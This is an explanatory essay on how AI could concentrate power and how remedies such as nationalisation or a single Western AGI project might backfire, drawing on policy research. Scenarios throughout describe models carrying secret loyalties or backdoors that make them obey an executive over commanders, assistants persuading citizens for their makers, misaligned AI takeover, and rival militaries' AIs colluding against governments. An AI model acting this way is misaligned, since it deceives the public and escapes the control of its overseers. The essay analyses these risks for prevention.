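# When Measures Against AI-Enabled Concentration of Power Backfire

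## Concentration of power through AI, and how a remedy can add to it

AI-enabled concentration of power is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will let a few people gain lasting control over everyone else. Researchers worry most about *extreme power concentration*, in which a very small group makes the decisions that matter for everyone, with no effective check. Proposals for preventing it include government oversight of AI companies, audits of AI models, and building data centres in more countries. Some of these measures could make extreme power concentration more likely, hand the power to someone else, or add to another danger of comparable size.

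Power is unequal now, but many people and institutions hold some of it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's overview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6 per cent of it.

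In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a scenario extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Entrenchment distinguishes these scenarios from most past dictatorships and monopolies. Dictators die, foreign powers intervene, and subjects strike or rebel. But in a fully automated economy, strikers would have no labour to withhold, and AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's goals after the ruler's death.

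### Why AI could concentrate power

Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and judges can rule against the government. Anyone who wants to seize power needs enough of these people to go along, which limits who can try it and what they can do afterwards. If AI systems do most of these people's work, a would-be ruler no longer needs their consent, and this limit disappears. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* calls this "coalition substitution". The same applies to other large undertakings. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A small group with a big enough AI workforce could take on projects of that size without persuading anyone else that they were a good idea.

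Ordinary workers have a more diffuse kind of leverage. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar pointed out that a state can lock people up but cannot confiscate their labour, so it has some reason to bargain with them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they needed human participation to function, and that this link weakens as machines replace people, even if nobody plans it.

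Automation also makes it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire today has trouble doing this because people have particular skills and refuse some jobs, and because organisations past a certain size gain little from extra staff. An AI system, however, can run in as many copies as the available chips allow. The owners of chips and capital therefore stand to gain far more than everyone else, and a few companies already control the supply of chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia made 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

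One developer might also pull far ahead of the rest. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how an *intelligence explosion*, very fast AI progress caused by AI systems that improve AI systems, could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. If AI sped up research tenfold, a company that kept a three-month lead would be ahead by thirty months of progress at the old pace. The government might then have nothing capable of checking the leader's systems except those systems themselves. The company could also keep its best models for its own use. That would be a case of *exclusive access*, where only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities.

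How much of this will happen is uncertain. An intelligence explosion might stall early enough for rivals to catch up, and strong commercial competition could keep good models widely available. Voters, courts and the press will resist losing influence if they notice it happening. Fear that their AI systems might turn on them could even deter would-be usurpers. However, Hadshar expects significant gaps between developers even without a dramatic explosion, and automation would weaken workers' bargaining position even if several companies stayed level with each other.

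### Three routes to control

Having the best AI does not by itself put anyone in charge of a country. 80,000 Hours describes three ways it could lead to such control, which could also work in combination.

A *power grab* is a deliberate, illegitimate seizure of control over a government, company or other institution; a coup is a power grab over a state. Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company instructs its models to train a *secret loyalty* into their successors, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Each generation passes the loyalty on, the army buys the models, and one day the models obey the executive instead of military commanders. When 80,000 Hours assessed the matter, the hidden objectives that researchers had trained into models were basic and easy to detect. Detection would become harder if only the suspected company had AI good enough to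 inspect the models.

A coup could succeed even if AI controlled only part of the army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win when the rest of the army believes the outcome is already decided and does not step in.

AI could concentrate power through economic dominance without anyone plotting it. For example, a government that draws nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies loses its financial reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of states that depend on oil or diamonds to treat their populations badly. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is still a democracy, but one case is not enough to establish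 why. Perhaps its institutions were strong enough before the oil money came, in which case other established democracies might also survive AI money. Or 30 per cent may be too little to do the damage, in which case Norway's example is not reassuring, because AI's share of revenue could approach 100 per cent.

In a more speculative version, a single company or country outgrows the rest of the world combined. Around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a developer with a temporary monopoly on AI could capture a good part of that. To outgrow everyone else, the developer would also have to stop its technology from spreading and give up gains from trade, so 80,000 Hours thinks this is possible only with a very concerted effort.

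The remaining route is damage to people's ability to understand events, since they can resist either development only if they notice it. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, citizens ask their AI assistants about a merger between two dominant AI companies, and the assistants, which those companies built, argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. Secrecy, the speed of change and lobbying tailored to individual legislators could have similar effects. Researchers have studied this route least. People may already be good at resisting persuasion, and 80,000 Hours doubts that confusion alone would give anyone control.

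But it could make the other two routes much easier. Hadshar's research notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, treat the whole problem as the erosion of checks: formal ones such as law and elections, the spread of money and military force among many people, and access to information. Losing one makes the others easier to remove. A court order means less when the people who defy it own most of the economy and voters cannot tell what is going on. The notes also distinguish concentration that someone seeks from concentration that emerges without a plan. This matters for remedies because a measure that catches plotters may do nothing about a tax base that gradually shifts away from wages.

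### Who might seize power

These scenarios mostly concern company leaders, heads of state and military officials, who have different advantages. A company leader gets access to new models before anyone outside the company and can influence their training. A head of state can push for AI in the army and the civil service to follow the leader's own orders instead of the constitution, and could later use it to cancel an election. A military official might control enough autonomous weapons to attempt a coup without persuading any soldiers to take part.

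*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), is the most recent attempt to compare these dangers in numbers. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. This figure is low mainly because the company's home government would be able to notice the growing threat and stop it.

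These are gut estimates, partly run through a simple model, and the ranges are wide. Cotra's worry about companies is based on a case in which that last safeguard fails because AI progress is so fast that the government depends on the company it would need to restrain. So much of the disagreement about whom to fear is probably about how fast AI will progress.

### Four ways a remedy can backfire

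A measure *backfires* when it raises the total risk that its designers meant to lower, or when it raises another grave risk by more than it lowers the first. It can backfire in four ways.

A remedy may create a new centre of power. A government could merge a country's AI developers into a single project and let no one else there train the most advanced models. This would stop any one company from getting ahead of the others, but whoever captured the project would control all of the country's most advanced AI development. Much smaller measures carry some of the same danger. Longview Philanthropy wants to fund ways of detecting secret loyalties in AI models, such as auditable logs of training data and an independent registry for checking model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It warns applicants that a state could misuse these mechanisms to control how companies train their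 models.

A measure may also cause *risk shifting*, which means making a power grab by one actor less likely but a power grab by another more likely. 80,000 Hours gives the example of stricter government oversight of AI companies, which could hinder an executive plotting a power grab but help an official plotting one. On nonplus's figures, halving the risk from company leaders acting alone would lower the overall risk by about four percentage points, and an equal rise in the risk from heads of government would cancel that reduction.

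Preventing concentration of power can also increase other dangers. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level so that none can dominate, but objects that a tighter race leaves each of them less slack for safety work. That raises the risk of *AI takeover*, the seizure of control by AI systems pursuing goals that no human gave them. Sharing advanced models widely may lead to *proliferation*, the spread of dangerous capabilities to actors who may misuse them, for instance to make biological weapons. Rival great powers that hold each other in check can also go to war. Preventing concentration can increase these three risks because some forms of concentration would reduce them. However, the struggle to concentrate power could make them worse, as the stakes rise and those afraid of losing take bigger gambles.

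Finally, a measure may provoke or inform the people it is meant to restrain. A detailed public account of how a small group could take over a government warns the public, but it also shows such a group how to do it. Those who stand to gain from concentrated power may organise against the remedies. And if everyone believes that others are about to seize power, some may try to seize it first. 80,000 Hours therefore favours work that power-seekers would struggle to use, such as transparency rules, over detailed descriptions of how a takeover would work.

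Each measure should therefore be judged by whether it lowers the total risk or only moves it. Alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, can lower it because they make it harder for both human plotters and misaligned AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. Tighter security at AI companies has mixed effects. It stops insiders from planting loyalties in models or misusing them, but it also concentrates power somewhat by slowing the spread of capabilities. 80,000 Hours expects the benefit to outweigh the harm, but that is a judgement, and nobody has measured either effect.

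Judging a measure's total effect also requires judging how bad each outcome would be. According to Hadshar's notes, there is no obvious reason to prefer power concentrated in human hands to power concentrated in AI systems. Someone who thinks AI takeover is far worse than a human dictatorship will accept measures that someone with the opposite view rejects, even if the two agree on every probability. The search for robust measures, which lower risk or at least do little harm in most plausible scenarios, is partly a way to cope with such disagreements.

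### A young field

Few people work on any of this. 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations", not all of them full time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million. Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals, which closed on 2 July 2026, offered grants of typically $100,000 to $2 million a year in twelve areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI that follows the law. Longview still described the field as at an early stage and short of people.

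The risk of backfiring shapes both organisations' advice. Longview asked applicants to consider how others could misuse their results and whether the work could worsen other extreme risks. 80,000 Hours recommends that most people keep the problem in mind for now and leave direct work to those well placed to do it, partly because badly executed plans could do harm. It also concedes that nobody knows yet what works, because so few people have tried anything. The case for or against most measures therefore rests on argument, historical comparison and rough forecasts like nonplus's.

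## The case for one project under public control

If a few companies are on track to hold too much power, a government could take control of the most advanced AI from them. The fullest version of this remedy is a single project for a country or an alliance, and researchers call the creation of one *centralisation*. Some proposals that people call nationalisation stop short of this and would leave several developers competing. Support for public control comes from two camps with little else in common. National-security writers want the state to run AI development much as it runs defence, to protect the technology from spies and stay ahead of China. Writers and politicians on the left want the public to own AI because its present owners answer to nobody.

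### The security argument

The best-known version of this argument is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of a safety team at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. Superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, would follow soon after and would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Aschenbrenner put superintelligence in the same category as nuclear weapons, writing, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise."

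Much of the case is about the theft of model weights. Whoever copies a model's weights has the model, so an American lead is worth little if China can steal them. Aschenbrenner thought that no private company could withstand a full-scale Chinese espionage campaign on its own. Researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and would have to work in rooms built for classified material. The data centres would also need protection against physical attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) made the same argument a year later, calling the leading American developers "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

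The rest of the case concerns safety. Competing companies may all rush through an intelligence explosion because any company that slows down alone will lose. A merged project with a comfortable lead could use some of it to delay a training run, for example by three months, while researchers worked out whether the next model would stay under control. Aschenbrenner thought regulation might achieve this if AI progressed more slowly, but he expected the situation to change every week and officials to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. It is far from certain that a merger would protect the model weights or slow the race.

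Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, perhaps under defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the project would not have to put researchers on the army's payroll. The developers would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, nonetheless calls this "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history".

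The plan does include some safeguards. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, whereas the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from Congress and the vice-president. Allied democracies would join under an agreement modeled on the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear research and agreed not to use the atomic bomb without each other's consent. Once the most dangerous period had passed, private companies would develop civilian uses, much as Boeing turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

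In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the Manhattan Project comparison. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, not a merger of them, and for a "DX" rating, which would give the project's orders priority with suppliers. These two specific requests were about speed and supply, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead over China partly so that the United States would have time to be careful.

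### The democratic argument

The case for public control starts with who owns AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, Spencer Ackerman (2026) likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. Ackerman objected to a draft law that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, saying it would let a model put up to 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or risk $1 billion of damage, before regulators could step in. The column also cited an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and still works at the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or help to inflate share prices. Neither possibility is a good reason to leave the companies in charge, but auditors with enough access could find out which is true without nationalisation.

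Many readers took the column for a bailout proposal. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied three days later that the owners should get nothing. France paid large sums to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Ackerman rejects that model because the matter is "a sovereignty question". The proposed legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. The Commission's DX rating is based on the same law.

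But having priority over a company's orders is far from owning the company. The American constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Confiscation would therefore probably need a new law and might still fail in court. This is a problem for Ackerman's side, because the strong courts that could block confiscation are also one of the main reasons to trust a government with AI.

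Others would wait to nationalize the companies until they get into financial trouble. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) give the most detailed plan of this kind in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They would split each company in two. The research and product side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, which already manages a research portfolio of $200 billion. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and investors would get no generous payout.

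Schneier and Sanders expect such laboratories to produce open models that serve the public, with no advertisers paying to promote their brands. They also expect scientists to cooperate instead of competing in separate training runs, and to build useful tools instead of pursuing AGI. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories, but running one is easier than taking over a frontier company. The condition for the American plan has not been met. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press.

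Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take shares in the largest AI companies without waiting for a crash. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, describes a bill introduced on 18 June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on these companies, payable in shares. An Associated Press report in Newsday gives the threshold as $200 million in annual AI sales. The shares would go into a fund worth about $7 trillion at the valuations of the time. A 5 per cent annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

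The voting rights matter more here than the money. A seven-member commission would use the public's shares to block decisions that hurt people and push for ones that help. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If every share carried one vote, half the shares could block a proposal but not pass one. The bill had no cosponsors when Fortune (2026) covered its introduction.

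Smaller stakes have attracted wider support. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Donald Trump was open to government shareholdings in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a 5 per cent stake in each leading company. Stakes of that size would bring the government revenue but very little control.

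Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public shareholding as a way to give citizens a say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. But they concede that the government's recent deals, including its 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, involved little or no public debate. The Intel stake is now worth five times what the government paid, so a public stake can make the public richer without giving citizens more say.

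Aschenbrenner's project would be secret, closely guarded and fast-moving, whereas Schneier and Sanders want AI development to be open, with fewer large training runs. Sanders also wants Americans to have "the ability to slow it down". But a government that nationalised AI for democratic reasons would face the same foreign spies and rivals, and could end up running a secret project like Aschenbrenner's.

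### Why public control might disperse power

The argument that giving a government more power would spread power out starts from the claim that AI has already put great power in few hands. On this view, public control would change who holds that power and on what terms. Public control is usually the option called radical, but Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the radical course is to bet that private chief executives will wield military power and become benevolent dictators.

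Elected governments also have checks that took centuries to develop. Voters can remove leaders, legislatures control money and hold hearings, and courts can overrule officials. Aschenbrenner calls this a "Burkean" argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted long-lasting institutions. The American military has the force to seize power today, but law, habit and generals who would refuse an illegal order prevent it. The United States also doesn't let private companies have nuclear arsenals as a check on the government's.

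Company boards have a much worse record. Aschenbrenner wrote that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. Schneier and Sanders describe a slower failure at OpenAI and then Anthropic, whose founders feared what corporations would do with AI and promised to develop it for humanity's benefit. Market incentives, they argue, turned both into the kind of corporation their founders feared. Internal controls are also weak, and Aschenbrenner warned that an unvetted employee could go rogue without anyone noticing.

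If this is right, moving control of AI from a company's board to a government increases the number of people who must cooperate before anyone can misuse it. An executive who wants to train a secret loyalty into a model might need only a few trusted engineers. A president who wanted to do the same in a public project would, at least on paper, have to get past Senate-confirmed managers, congressional committees, inspectors and judges.

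Comparing a board alone with a government alone would be a mistake, however, because executives of private companies already face courts and legislatures as well as their boards. Public ownership removes the board and makes the state both the developer and the authority that polices it. In Lichtenberg's coverage of the debate, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected to nationalisation on these grounds, warning of "corporate-government fusion". The Burkean argument also relies on generals who refuse orders, and they may matter less once AI does the soldiers' work. The case for public control is therefore strongest where its supporters can name checks that would still work with far fewer people inside the government. Sanders's commission is one attempt to provide such a check, but the president would choose its members, even if only from a list.

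### A company stronger than a state

Cotra's account of how a small lead could become decisive also includes the best reason for not simply leaving the companies alone. Societies will need AI to protect themselves from AI that finds holes in software, runs sophisticated frauds or pilots drones that can hunt people down, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This dependence is tolerable while several developers have systems of similar quality, because a government can use one to check another. Once one company pulls far ahead, people might have to rely on its AI for protection against that same AI, which Cotra illustrates with Anthropic's model, Claude.

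The company could then gain control through secret loyalties in the models it sells to the army and the police. Or it could sell nothing and use a vast workforce of superintelligent AI to develop advanced weapons, until it threatened the American military. Cotra considers the second possibility plausible if AI progress is fast enough, and she writes that "private companies should not have the power of nation states."

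Supporters of public control see this as a reason to nationalise early. Ordinary regulation depends on the state being stronger than the company and able to understand what the company is doing. They argue that both conditions could fail within months, and that it would then be too late to nationalise. Aschenbrenner had made the related point that an executive attempting a coup would not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them.

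Cotra herself draws a different conclusion. One of her proposals would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a private advantage. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, and to maintain internal controls against secret tampering. An outside body would verify compliance with both. The rules would address exclusive access and secret loyalties directly, without changing ownership.

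Public ownership would let the government appoint the managers and see the training records without asking permission, which could matter if a company stalled or lied. But if the state lacks the expertise to inspect a model as a regulator, becoming the owner would not provide it. Ownership also would not help with another of Cotra's worries, that the AI systems running rival militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments. And the argument for taking over any company is much weaker if progress is gradual.

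### Is centralisation inevitable?

Some supporters of a single project think debating its merits hardly matters, because one is coming anyway. Aschenbrenner's main claim in his chapter on the project was that it will happen, and he left open whether it would be good. On this view, if a project is bound to happen, starting early is better than merging the companies in a panic after China has stolen their model weights.

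*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, agrees that if centralisation is coming, people should work on a good version now. But it rejects the claim that centralisation is coming, and answers three arguments for that claim.

One argument is that training will become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the number of developers depends on revenue as well as cost. Suppose customers pay a total of *R* for advanced AI and each developer must spend *C* to compete. If developers share the revenue equally, the market can support about *R*/*C* of them. A second developer therefore has a reason to enter when *R* is more than double *C*, however large *C* is. A single project might waste less money, but markets do not always reach the most efficient outcome, and competition may produce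 enough innovation to make up for the duplicated spending. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a monopoly.

This reply is weak because *R* does not stay fixed when competitors enter. Schneier and Sanders observe that the best models behave much alike, which pushes prices down, so two companies may share less revenue than one monopolist would collect. Lichtenberg reports mixed figures for 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, and the company was heading for its first profitable quarter. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion over the year. In 2025 xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. Some of these companies may well fail or merge. But Anthropic was close to covering its costs while it still had strong competitors, which is hard to reconcile with a market that has room for only one company.

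The next argument is that the first company to automate AI research will gain a decisive lead and become the only developer that matters. People in the industry take this seriously. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman has described to OpenAI's staff an outcome in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Forethought is also very concerned about this, but thinks governments can cap the lead by overseeing how the leader trains and uses its models, or by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

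They could also make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power is adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This rule would keep working in an intelligence explosion because it limits the gap in capability rather than the gap in time. If effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, competitors could buy a model about a year behind the leader's. If it grew tenfold in a month, they could buy one about a month behind.

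Hadshar and Davidson believe that measures like these, done well, could make a decisive lead very unlikely, although the leader would still be hugely powerful. Doing them well requires someone to write the rules before the lead opens up and enforce them afterwards, against a company that the government may by then depend on. Selling weights also spreads dangerous capabilities. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a decisive lead is inevitable, but it gives little assurance that governments will prevent one.

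The last argument is that national security will force the government to step in. Forethought agrees that the government will want to be heavily involved, but points out that it can be involved through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. Aschenbrenner's own comparison to Boeing and Lockheed Martin supports this, since the Pentagon buys from both. The Commission's programme would also have worked through contracts with several firms. The 2026 proposals mostly keep the companies separate too. Trump spoke of stakes in three developers, Altman of stakes in all the leading ones, and Sanders's bill would take half of each large company without merging any of them. That bill is a borderline case, though, because one commission with half the votes in every major developer could coordinate them almost as if they were one company.

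The forecast may still come true. Its date has not arrived, and some executives expect something like it. According to Lichtenberg, Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, told fellow executives for months that the government would nationalise their companies. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Aschenbrenner used Covid as a precedent for a sudden change of course. In early 2020 American officials were still playing it down, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than a tenth of national income. A frightening demonstration of AI, or proof that China had stolen a model, could have a similar effect. Officials would then have to design the project's checks in a hurry, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner found that hardly anyone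 had started to work on them.

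## The case that one project would concentrate power further

Critics of centralisation argue that a single merged developer would hold more power than any company it replaced, and would share it with the government that is supposed to keep it in check. This would undermine the aim of those who support public control as a way to take power away from a few companies. Hadshar and Davidson make this argument in the same Forethought note in which they deny that centralisation is inevitable. They consider centralising either by merging all the Western developers or by shutting down all but the leader. In practice, "Western" means American, because they expect no serious developers outside the United States and China.

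### What would disappear with the rivals

A single project would combine the chips, staff and money now divided among several developers. It would also have no rival developers, which are the organisations best placed to catch misconduct. Few people outside the leading companies can examine a powerful model and judge whether its developer has tampered with it. Rival developers have the skill to do so, and they gain customers when a competitor is disgraced. Forethought expects several projects to scrutinise one another and compete to offer guarantees that their models serve society and not just their makers. A government could appoint inspectors for a single project, but no competitor would profit from exposing it.

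Competition also gets technology to customers. A developer with rivals has to sell better models sooner and at lower prices, so the rest of the world becomes more capable too. A monopolist has much less reason to sell its best model and could keep exclusive access to it. When a reader commented on the Forethought note that people could simply wait a few more years, one of its two authors replied that the concern was the gap in capability, not the delay itself, because even a short period in which a few people have far better AI than everyone else could make totalitarian rule more likely.

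Having several projects would reduce this danger but not remove it. During an intelligence explosion, a company might gain more by using its best model for research than by selling it. Cotra proposes making companies sell any model they use internally, a rule that would be unnecessary if competition always made them do so.

Hadshar and Davidson also expect a merger to bring the project and the government closer together. Officials will work with AI developers however many there are, but the president's time is limited, and the managers of a single project would get all the attention the president gives to AI developers. The project would also get more of the state's other resources, and each side would become less able to act without the other. With several developers, a company could turn down an improper request, and the government could prosecute one company without halting the country's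 whole AI programme. A merger would also create in advance much of the alliance between a head of government and an AI company that nonplus worries about.

All this makes secret loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. In the note, secret loyalties include backdoors, which someone can trigger later, and advice that subtly favours the developer's interests. If there were several projects, an army could ask one developer to examine another's model before buying it. Suppose, for illustration, that each examiner independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one finds it is then 51 per cent with two examiners and 83 per cent with five.

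Real examiners would do worse than this if they all used the same methods and missed the same things. They would also need more access than a customer has, because a rival that can only send questions to a model may never hit on the trigger for a backdoor. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that competition could also make loyalties easier to plant, because an executive in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping internal checks.

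A well-written charter might require a single project to sell access, publish its risk analyses and stay out of political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would help, but less than competition would. Companies with rivals sell and improve their products because they would otherwise go out of business, whereas a monopoly would follow its charter only as long as the policy lasted. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to explaining what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

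### A tentative verdict

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", because of the concentration of power. Its overall position is weaker, namely that nobody can say with confidence whether the effect would be good or bad. The guess depends on the benefits being small. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would do much to slow the race with China or keep model weights from Chinese spies, and they think regulation could restrain racing among American companies. They list seven ways in which they could be wrong:

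- Good enough security may be possible for one project but not for several.
- Regulators may fail to restrain the race between companies, since good regulation is hard in such a young field.
- China may speed up less than the United States in response to a merger, for instance because it lacks chips.
- Someone may find a reliable way to make a single project sell access and to prevent coups within it.
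- AI takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons may be a big enough danger to outweigh the concentration of power.
- The single project that is politically achievable may be very good, or the achievable arrangement with several projects may be bad.
- Centralisation may be inevitable after all.

Whether merging AI projects into one is a good idea depends heavily on the risk of AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled the trade-off between this risk and concentration of power. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent could accept everything they say about power and still want a merger, if it made AI safer.

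Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a single project and several regulated companies would both need a competent government to work well. Officials who could run an accountable monopoly could probably regulate five companies well too, so it is misleading to compare a well-run single project with badly regulated companies, or the reverse. They conclude that the quality of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects, and they would rather people worked on improving both than on promoting one.

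A commenter on the Forethought note pointed out a danger the note had omitted. Each project that builds AGI might produce a misaligned system, and one such system might be enough for a catastrophe. If each project has an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one failure is 5 per cent with one project, 14 per cent with three and 26 per cent with six. One of the note's authors replied that a single responsible developer could also rescue the others, for example by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it. The author also thought a misaligned system would do less harm if powerful, well-aligned systems existed alongside it.

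In 2025 that author, by then more worried about racing, wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. This makes sense if the main benefit of competition is that outsiders can check each project. The first outside examiner helps much more than the fifth, while every extra project adds to the risk of an accident.

### Winning the race and losing democracy at home

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence before China so that liberal democracy survives. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that victory could end liberal democracy in the winning country. For the sake of argument, they accept the premises of people who want to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. One company, one project leader or one part of the security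 services might control the winning country's system. An advantage big enough to defeat rival great powers would also be enough to defeat everyone else at home, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed.

Superior force alone does not lead to this result, as Aschenbrenner's Burkean argument about the American military shows. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, so the case against racing also needs the premise that a few people could direct a superintelligence and that it would do whatever they told it.

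Katzke and Futerman partly address this by arguing that a superintelligence would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles would take law, political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering, and they doubt anyone could finish the work during a race. They are also unsure that any institution could limit so much power. If none could, the best possible outcome would be "enlightened despotism" rather than what the race was meant to protect.

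Critics of a single project also object to its secrecy. A project in a race would work fast, out of sight and without public input, so nobody could hold it to account for the system it produced. Legislators and judges cannot object in time to the loyalties or orders built into a model if they learn about them only once the model is in use. Secrecy might not even hide the project from China, and Chinese intelligence could end up knowing more about it than Americans do. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity, and that the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

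A single project does not need this much secrecy to be secure. It could protect its model weights and algorithms while publishing its chain of command, its test results and the principles it trains into its models. Keeping the companies separate would not guarantee openness either. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she expected very little transparency by default about who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals the big players are making.

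Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to race at all. They do not argue for several projects either, because a private company that won the race would have the same hold over its own country. Hadshar and Davidson's case for several projects depends on the developers staying close enough to check one another. If one developer is going to pull decisively ahead, starting with five helps little, and it matters more who controls the winner.

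Forethought's *AGI and World Government* is much more favourable to governments. It argues that if a private company built AGI first and grew into something like a world government, power would lie with its largest shareholders, a small part of society. It also argues that democratic government has a better record and more legitimacy, and predicts that the state will eventually step in, hastily and without involving other countries. One can therefore prefer several companies while they are evenly matched and a government once they are not.

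### Power without outside pressure

Some critics would object to a project capable of taking over the world even if good people ran it. They compare it to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise characters refuse because they fear what it would do to them. Part of the objection is that every other country, company and person would live at the project's mercy, which the critics consider morally wrong even if the project treated them well, just as slavery is wrong under a kind master.

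The objection also concerns how power changes people. Most people and organisations behave decently partly because others reward them when they do and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power escapes this pressure. Subordinates keep bad news from the leader, and the people most willing to cut ethical corners have the best chance of becoming leader. Even a well-meaning leader has a reason to postpone sharing power, since keeping it leaves every option open.

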